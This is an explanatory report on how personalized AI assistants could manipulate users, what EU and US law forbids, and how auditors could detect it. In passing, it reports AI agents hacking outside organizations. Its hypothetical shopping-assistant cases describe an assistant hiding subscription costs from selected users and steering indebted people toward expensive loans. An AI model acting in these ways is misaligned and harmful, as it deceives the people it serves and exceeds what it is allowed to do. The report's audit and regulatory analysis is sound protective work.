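*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict words, imitate example answers and choose the response that a reward model would prefer. Some exercises also demonstrate emotional appeals and personalization. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular reason,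 or recommended hotels, featuring certain ones.

The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The result is fragile, with a p-value of 0.045 and a confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose any real money.

It is unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted persuasion. The tutorial group was persuaded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the training may also make people less receptive to good advice.

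Fan and colleagues also see signs of better judgment, partly because the tutorial group rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did. This is strange evidence of success, because they themselves found that 23% of the chatbot's sentences used biased information and 15% appealed to scarcity. People who had learned to recognize manipulation should, if anything, have trusted it less. Fan and colleagues have not yet tested how long the tutorial's effects last.

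## What do current rules forbid, and how could an audit find a breach?

EU law bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit certain vulnerabilities, but only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A shopping assistant that used someone's user vector to sell them an overpriced fitness tracker would probably escape those bans, though it could still break data protection or consumer law. US law relies mainly on older rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. An auditor could find some breaches by giving the assistant the same request with different user vectors. Proving that personalization changes what people buy takes thousands of customers, sometimes millions, and usually the company's cooperation.

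### The EU's two bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists prohibited practices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its two bans on manipulation. The table follows the wording of those bans in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

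| Condition | Ban on manipulative techniques | Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behavior | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
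| Decision | One that the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate condition |
| Harm | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely |

Both bans cover systems that have this effect as well as systems that aim for it, so they can apply to unintended manipulation, which training on users' ratings can produce. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the first ban, despite its word "purposefully", even if the company did not mean to cause harm, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read "purposefully" more strictly.

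Loneliness and a need for reassurance are not on the second ban's list of vulnerabilities. A company that exploited them would break that ban only if the loneliness or need resulted from the person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The first ban has no such list, but it requires proof of a manipulative or deceptive technique.

### How much harm is significant?

The guidelines cover financial, physical and psychological harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, regulators applying them should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate. The guidelines' examples include an algorithm that targets low-income postcodes with ads for predatory loans, and a therapy chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities toward expensive medical products.

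The EU AI Act's preamble says that AI-based advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes. The European Commission's guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion", which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarizes as persuasion that is transparent, supports free and informed consent, and follows other laws.

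The harm threshold is poorly suited to psychological targeting, which tends to have small effects on many people. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the effect on each individual must be significant. If an assistant talked a million people into wasting €20 each, they would lose €20 million in total, but a regulator might struggle to show significant harm to any one of them.

The first ban also applies only if the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, which is hard to prove for any one buyer. Suppose a randomized trial found 151 purchases per million people with matched ads and 98 with mismatched ones, the rates in the Facebook beauty campaign. About 53 of the 151 buyers would not have bought after seeing a mismatched ad, but nobody could say which 53. A regulator would probably have to argue from the effect on the whole group, which the ban's wording allows, or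 from internal documents about what the company was trying to do.

### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them only since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*. No regulator appears to have announced a decision under either ban on manipulation.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) examined whether the list of prohibited practices needed changing. Most of the EU countries consulted saw no need, partly because they had little experience of enforcing it. In a public consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans. Several raised manipulative interface design, addictive design and AI companions. The Commission replied that the existing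 bans cover the worst cases and that it would monitor the rest. That may be right, but it is unclear how severe a case must be to fall under the bans, because none has been decided yet.

The July amendments added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026, but they cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The amendments also settled who enforces the Act against chatbots. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, as well as those that are part of very large platforms or search engines. A national regulator would normally supervise a retailer's assistant built on another company's model.

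So far, the AI Office has focused on other dangers. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarizing a Euronews report, reports that the office asked both companies for information after their AI agents hacked outside organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. These cases will show how willing the office is to use its powers, but they won't clarify what counts as manipulation.

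### EU limits on profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better fit for a reused user vector because it doesn't require proof of harm. A vector linked to someone's account is personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for using it and must tell the user what it is for. A company that collected ratings to improve answers can use them for sales only if it has consent or another legal ground, or can show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Users can also object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the company then has to stop.

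The GDPR sets stricter rules for data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. A user vector that let a company infer someone's religion could therefore fall under the stricter rules, even if none of its numbers were labeled "religion". The GDPR also requires companies to treat people's data fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this as forbidding manipulative design that leads people to make choices against their own privacy.

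The Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through interface design, to target ads by using sensitive data to profile people, or to target ads at minors by profiling them. A shopping assistant inside an online marketplace would probably have to follow these rules. It is less clear whether ChatGPT must, because the bans apply to platforms and ChatGPT has been designated a search engine. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT was a very large online search engine. This designation brings other duties, including assessing risks to users' mental well-being, but OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

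Political ads have had their own EU regulation since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected the data from those people and obtained separate, explicit consent for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions, even with consent. Google and Meta responded by no longer carrying political ads in the EU. A political campaign wanting to reuse a chatbot company's user vectors would therefore face a much clearer prohibition than a shop would.

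### Federal and state rules in the United States

The most important federal rule here is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Neither test depends on whether the company used AI or a psychological profile.

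Section 5 also lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce a company's own promises. OpenAI, for example, says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the FTC could treat breaking such a promise as deception. In 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users about the data it collected, and ordered the firm to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. A similar order could cover user vectors. The FTC has also acted against manipulative shopping interfaces. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

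State laws fill some of the gaps:

- California's privacy law treats inferences about a person's preferences or "psychological trends" as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. That is close to a description of a user vector. Californians can ask to see and delete such information, and can stop businesses from sharing it for ads based on what they do elsewhere online. This last right doesn't clearly cover a company that uses its own chat records to sell things in its own chat.
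- California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. California's law lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, but it excludes bots that only provide customer service.
- Texas bans AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime.
- New York requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. A business that personalizes only the sales pitch has no such duty under that law.

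### Three versions of a shopping assistant

Suppose a company has learned user vectors from ratings of its chatbot's answers and now uses them in a shopping assistant. A manufacturer pays the company for each fitness tracker the assistant sells. The tracker is cheap but needs a costly subscription. Whether the company breaks the law depends on how the assistant uses each user's vector.

| What the assistant does | The AI Act's bans | Other EU law | US law |
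|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the tone of an accurate pitch labeled as sponsored | Probably lawful persuasion | The reuse needs a legal basis, and users can object | Generally legal, unless the company promised not to |
| Hides the subscription from users who seem unlikely to ask | Deceptive, but the harm may be too small | Probably breaks consumer law | Probably deceptive |
| Steers people in debt toward an expensive loan to pay for it | Probably banned | Probably breaks consumer law, and perhaps the GDPR | Possibly unfair, and deceptive if it hides the cost |

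The first version is the most likely in practice. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. The main legal question would be whether the company could reuse the ratings.

In the second version, the EU's consumer law is more useful than the AI Act. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to influence the average consumer's decision to buy, and doesn't have to prove significant harm. One difficulty is that the assistant hides the fee only from selected users, and an average consumer might well have asked about it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average-consumer standard may not help when an AI system tailors its messages to individuals. Consumer law gives extra protection to identifiable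 vulnerable groups, but people who happen to be easy for a model to persuade may not form one.

Only the third version clearly resembles the Commission's examples. Even then, a regulator would need to know that the assistant treats people in debt differently, and customers can't see what it tells anyone else. The law is therefore likely to be less strict in practice than on paper, unless someone can compare what the assistant tells different users.

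### What AI companies promise to test

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks". *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a Commission statement that includes "harmful manipulation" among these risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, describes this risk as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behavior and mentions personalized targeting.

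The companies' own safety frameworks have treated manipulation very differently:

| Company and version | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Sets a danger threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, leaving it to usage policies and rules for model behavior |
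| Anthropic, October 2024 | Acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitments, because it considered the capability too poorly understood |

OpenAI's decision looks questionable now that AI has outperformed elite debaters at changing people's minds, but the company reasonably argued that a framework for catastrophic risks is the wrong place to address everyday persuasion. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't cover everyday persuasion either, since a shopping assistant that overcharged its users would fall far below it.

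The companies have mostly tested how persuasive a model is, not whether a product uses a person's profile against them. Before dropping persuasion, OpenAI compared its models' arguments with people's posts on a Reddit debating forum, and had models try to talk another AI into giving them money. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* came closer to real use, with human participants and conversations about public policy, finance and health. It found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behavior. An auditor who only counts suspicious phrases could therefore miss effective manipulation or flag tactics that don't work.

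### Same request, different user vector

The cheapest way to audit the shopping assistant is to keep the request fixed and change only the user vector. An auditor could ask "Which fitness tracker should I buy?" with one user's vector, then with another's, and compare the answers. Customers don't have to take part, so nobody risks buying a bad product.

The auditor should decide in advance which differences are acceptable. Under bounded personalization, tone may vary but important facts may not. For each answer, raters who don't know which vector produced it could record:

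- Facts: whether it mentions the subscription, the total cost and the sponsor.
- Options: which products it lists, in what order and at what prices, and whether it suggests buying nothing.
- Pressure: whether it flatters the user, invents urgency or discourages comparison.
- Length: how many claims it makes for each option, because making more claims seems to be more persuasive.

The assistant can answer the same request differently by chance, so the auditor also needs to run each vector more than once. Suppose the assistant mentions the subscription in 95% of answers with one vector and 70% with another. If repeated runs with the same vector differ by only two or three percentage points, the change of vector almost certainly caused the difference between 95% and 70%.

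The auditor needs many vectors because the assistant may mistreat only a few people. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, an auditor who draws 50 vectors at random has a 36% chance of missing all of those users. With 149 vectors, the chance falls below 5%. Running each of 200 requests twice with each of 150 vectors would produce 60,000 answers. AI raters could grade them all, and people could check a sample.

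The auditor can run this test only if the company provides an interface for inserting a vector. The auditor should also separately swap the assistant's written memory of the user and the earlier messages, since either could reveal who is vulnerable and swapping only the vector would miss targeting based on them. A complete swap test can show that the assistant treats people differently, but not that the difference changes what they buy.

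Outsiders can attempt a weaker version with test accounts. One set of accounts could spend several weeks approving of reassuring answers while another set approves of blunt ones. All the accounts would then ask for the same product. But artificial users may not produce realistic vectors, so if the answers don't differ, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant is fair or never learned the accounts' preferences.

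### Are vulnerable users treated worse?

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find harm to a small group. Suppose that personalization raises the share of vulnerable users who buy an unsuitable product from 10% to 20% and affects nobody else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.2%. A trial would need about 360,000 people in each group to detect this increase reliably. If it included only vulnerable users, about 200 in each group would be enough.

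The auditor therefore has good reason to identify vulnerable users before the trial, for example by recruiting people who say that they are in debt or have a gambling problem. If only half of the people labeled vulnerable really are, the trial needs about 700 people per group instead of 200. The trial would also miss any weakness that the assistant had learned to exploit but the auditor hadn't thought of. To reduce this risk, the auditor could first use the swap test to find the vectors that produce the worst answers, and then ask the users they belong to about their circumstances, with their consent.

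An audit that records who is vulnerable creates the kind of sensitive data it is supposed to protect. Since July 2026, the AI Act has allowed more companies to process data on health, religion and similar matters when this is strictly necessary to detect certain harmful biases. They must keep the data secure, delete them afterward and not let other parties access them. It is unclear whether manipulating vulnerable people counts as such a bias. Even if it does, the ban on access by other parties makes the rule far more useful to a company's internal auditors than to independent ones, who would probably need participants' explicit consent.

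### Where do the preference data go?

An assistant could pass a swap test while the company uses the same preferences elsewhere, for example to choose ads. To check for this, an auditor could trace each thumbs up through the company's databases, training runs and user vectors to every system that reads them. The auditor would need the code, the access logs, a list of the advertising model's inputs and interviews with staff.

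Documents can be out of date, so the auditor should also test the connection directly, for example by ranking the same ads for the same user with and without the vector. If the ranking changes, the ad system uses the vector or something derived from it. The auditor can then delete the user's ratings and check whether their influence disappears from later rankings.

Outsiders could set up pairs of accounts that have identical conversations but rate the answers differently, then compare the ads each account receives. Ad auctions vary from minute to minute, so this would take many pairs. European users can also ask a company for a copy of their personal data and the purposes it is used for. If the company sent back a list of unlabeled numbers, it wouldn't reveal much, but it would prove that the company keeps a profile.

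Tracing is the best test of whether a company respects the GDPR's purpose limits, because a company can breach them even if the targeting doesn't work. Tracing can't show how the targeting affects customers, though, or stop a company from connecting the systems after the audit.

### A randomized trial against a generic version

Only a randomized trial can show how much the user vector changes what people do. The company would randomly assign some customers to the personalized assistant and others to a generic version that scores answers with a shared reward model. A third group could receive answers based on a stranger's vector. If the first and third groups bought equally often, any increase in purchases over the generic version would not come from fitting answers to the individual.

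The size of the trial depends on how common purchases are and how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. A standard approximation is:

people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average purchase rate and d is the difference between the groups. The factor of 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of one percentage point around a 10% rate, the calculation is 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 14,400.

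| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| One percentage point around a 10% rate | 14,400 |
| Half a percentage point around a 10% rate | 57,600 |
| 98 versus 151 purchases per million | About 700,000 |
| 136 versus 151 purchases per million | About 10 million |

The third row uses the beauty campaign's rates for mismatched and matched ads. The fourth compares its matched ads with the nearest thing it had to a generic ad, which is the comparison an auditor of personalization would care about. Almost no one could run a trial with two groups of 10 million, but the largest AI companies could. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU.

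Smaller trials can still rule out large effects, but a company shouldn't present a failure to find an effect as proof of safety. If 10% of people bought in each of two groups of 14,400, the 95% confidence interval would still include increases of up to about 0.7 percentage points. Among ten million users, an increase of that size would mean about 70,000 extra purchases.

Higher sales don't prove manipulation, because better recommendations also increase sales. The trial should record what customers paid, whether a cheaper product would have met their needs, and how many returned the product or canceled the subscription. A few weeks later, the auditor could show customers all the relevant facts and ask whether they would make the same choice again. If the personalized assistant sold more trackers and a larger share of its customers regretted buying them, that would be good evidence of a problem.

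The trial would miss effects that appear only after it ends, including gradual changes in what people want. It would also miss harm to small groups unless it included enough of their members. The trial itself must also be legal. The AI Act exempts most research done before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The safest design is to switch off personalization for some customers of an existing product, so the audit never creates a more manipulative version than the one people already use.

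### Who can get access?

The table lists what an auditor would need for each test and what the test could miss.

| Test | Access needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the user vector | An interface for inserting vectors, or test accounts as a weaker substitute | Whether different answers change behavior |
| Compare vulnerable users | Consenting participants or sensitive user data | Weaknesses that the auditor did not consider |
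| Trace preference data | Code, logs, model inputs and staff | Effects on customers, and later changes to the systems |
| Randomized trial | Control over which version each customer gets, plus purchase and return records | Slow effects, rare harms and the reason for any difference |

Outside auditors currently depend on companies' goodwill for most of this, but the DSA should reduce that dependence somewhat from January 2027. ChatGPT will need regular independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks, and that OpenAI will have to include its advertising in its risk assessment and publish a repository of its ads. Other researchers will get access only to data already public on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes private conversations.

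None of this guarantees that an auditor could run the tests above. An ad repository can show which groups an advertiser meant to reach, but not how a user vector affected one person's answer. A right to data also doesn't include a right to run experiments on a company's customers. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that how far the DSA covers ChatGPT's ordinary chat, as opposed to its search function, is unsettled, although they see a case for including ordinary chat.

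The rules also make it harder to combine evidence. When an AI system is part of a very large search engine, regulators are supposed to begin with the search engine's DSA risk assessments and audits. But they can use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If a DSA audit found signs of banned manipulation, the AI Office might have to collect the evidence again in its own investigation.

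In the United States, the FTC can order companies to hand over information even when it hasn't accused them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test and make money from companion chatbots. Independent researchers have no general right to demand such information. Gârbacea wants independent audits of personalized systems, along with testers who try to push the systems into harmful adaptations, but doesn't specify who would give these auditors access.

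### Audits so far

Nobody appears to have published an audit that swapped user vectors in a commercial assistant, or a randomized trial of whether such vectors lead customers to make worse purchases. The closest published test is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of sycophancy, which compared the answers models gave when they had the user's profile, someone else's profile or no profile. It shows that a swap test can detect harmful adaptation, but it used profiles written in words rather than vectors and did not measure anyone's behavior.

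AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, is a better test of the legal route. The nonprofit is using the DSA's access for vetted researchers to study whether the summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. The investigation isn't about personalization, but researchers could use the same procedure to request data on ChatGPT's ads. A refusal would at least give regulators a specific request to rule on.
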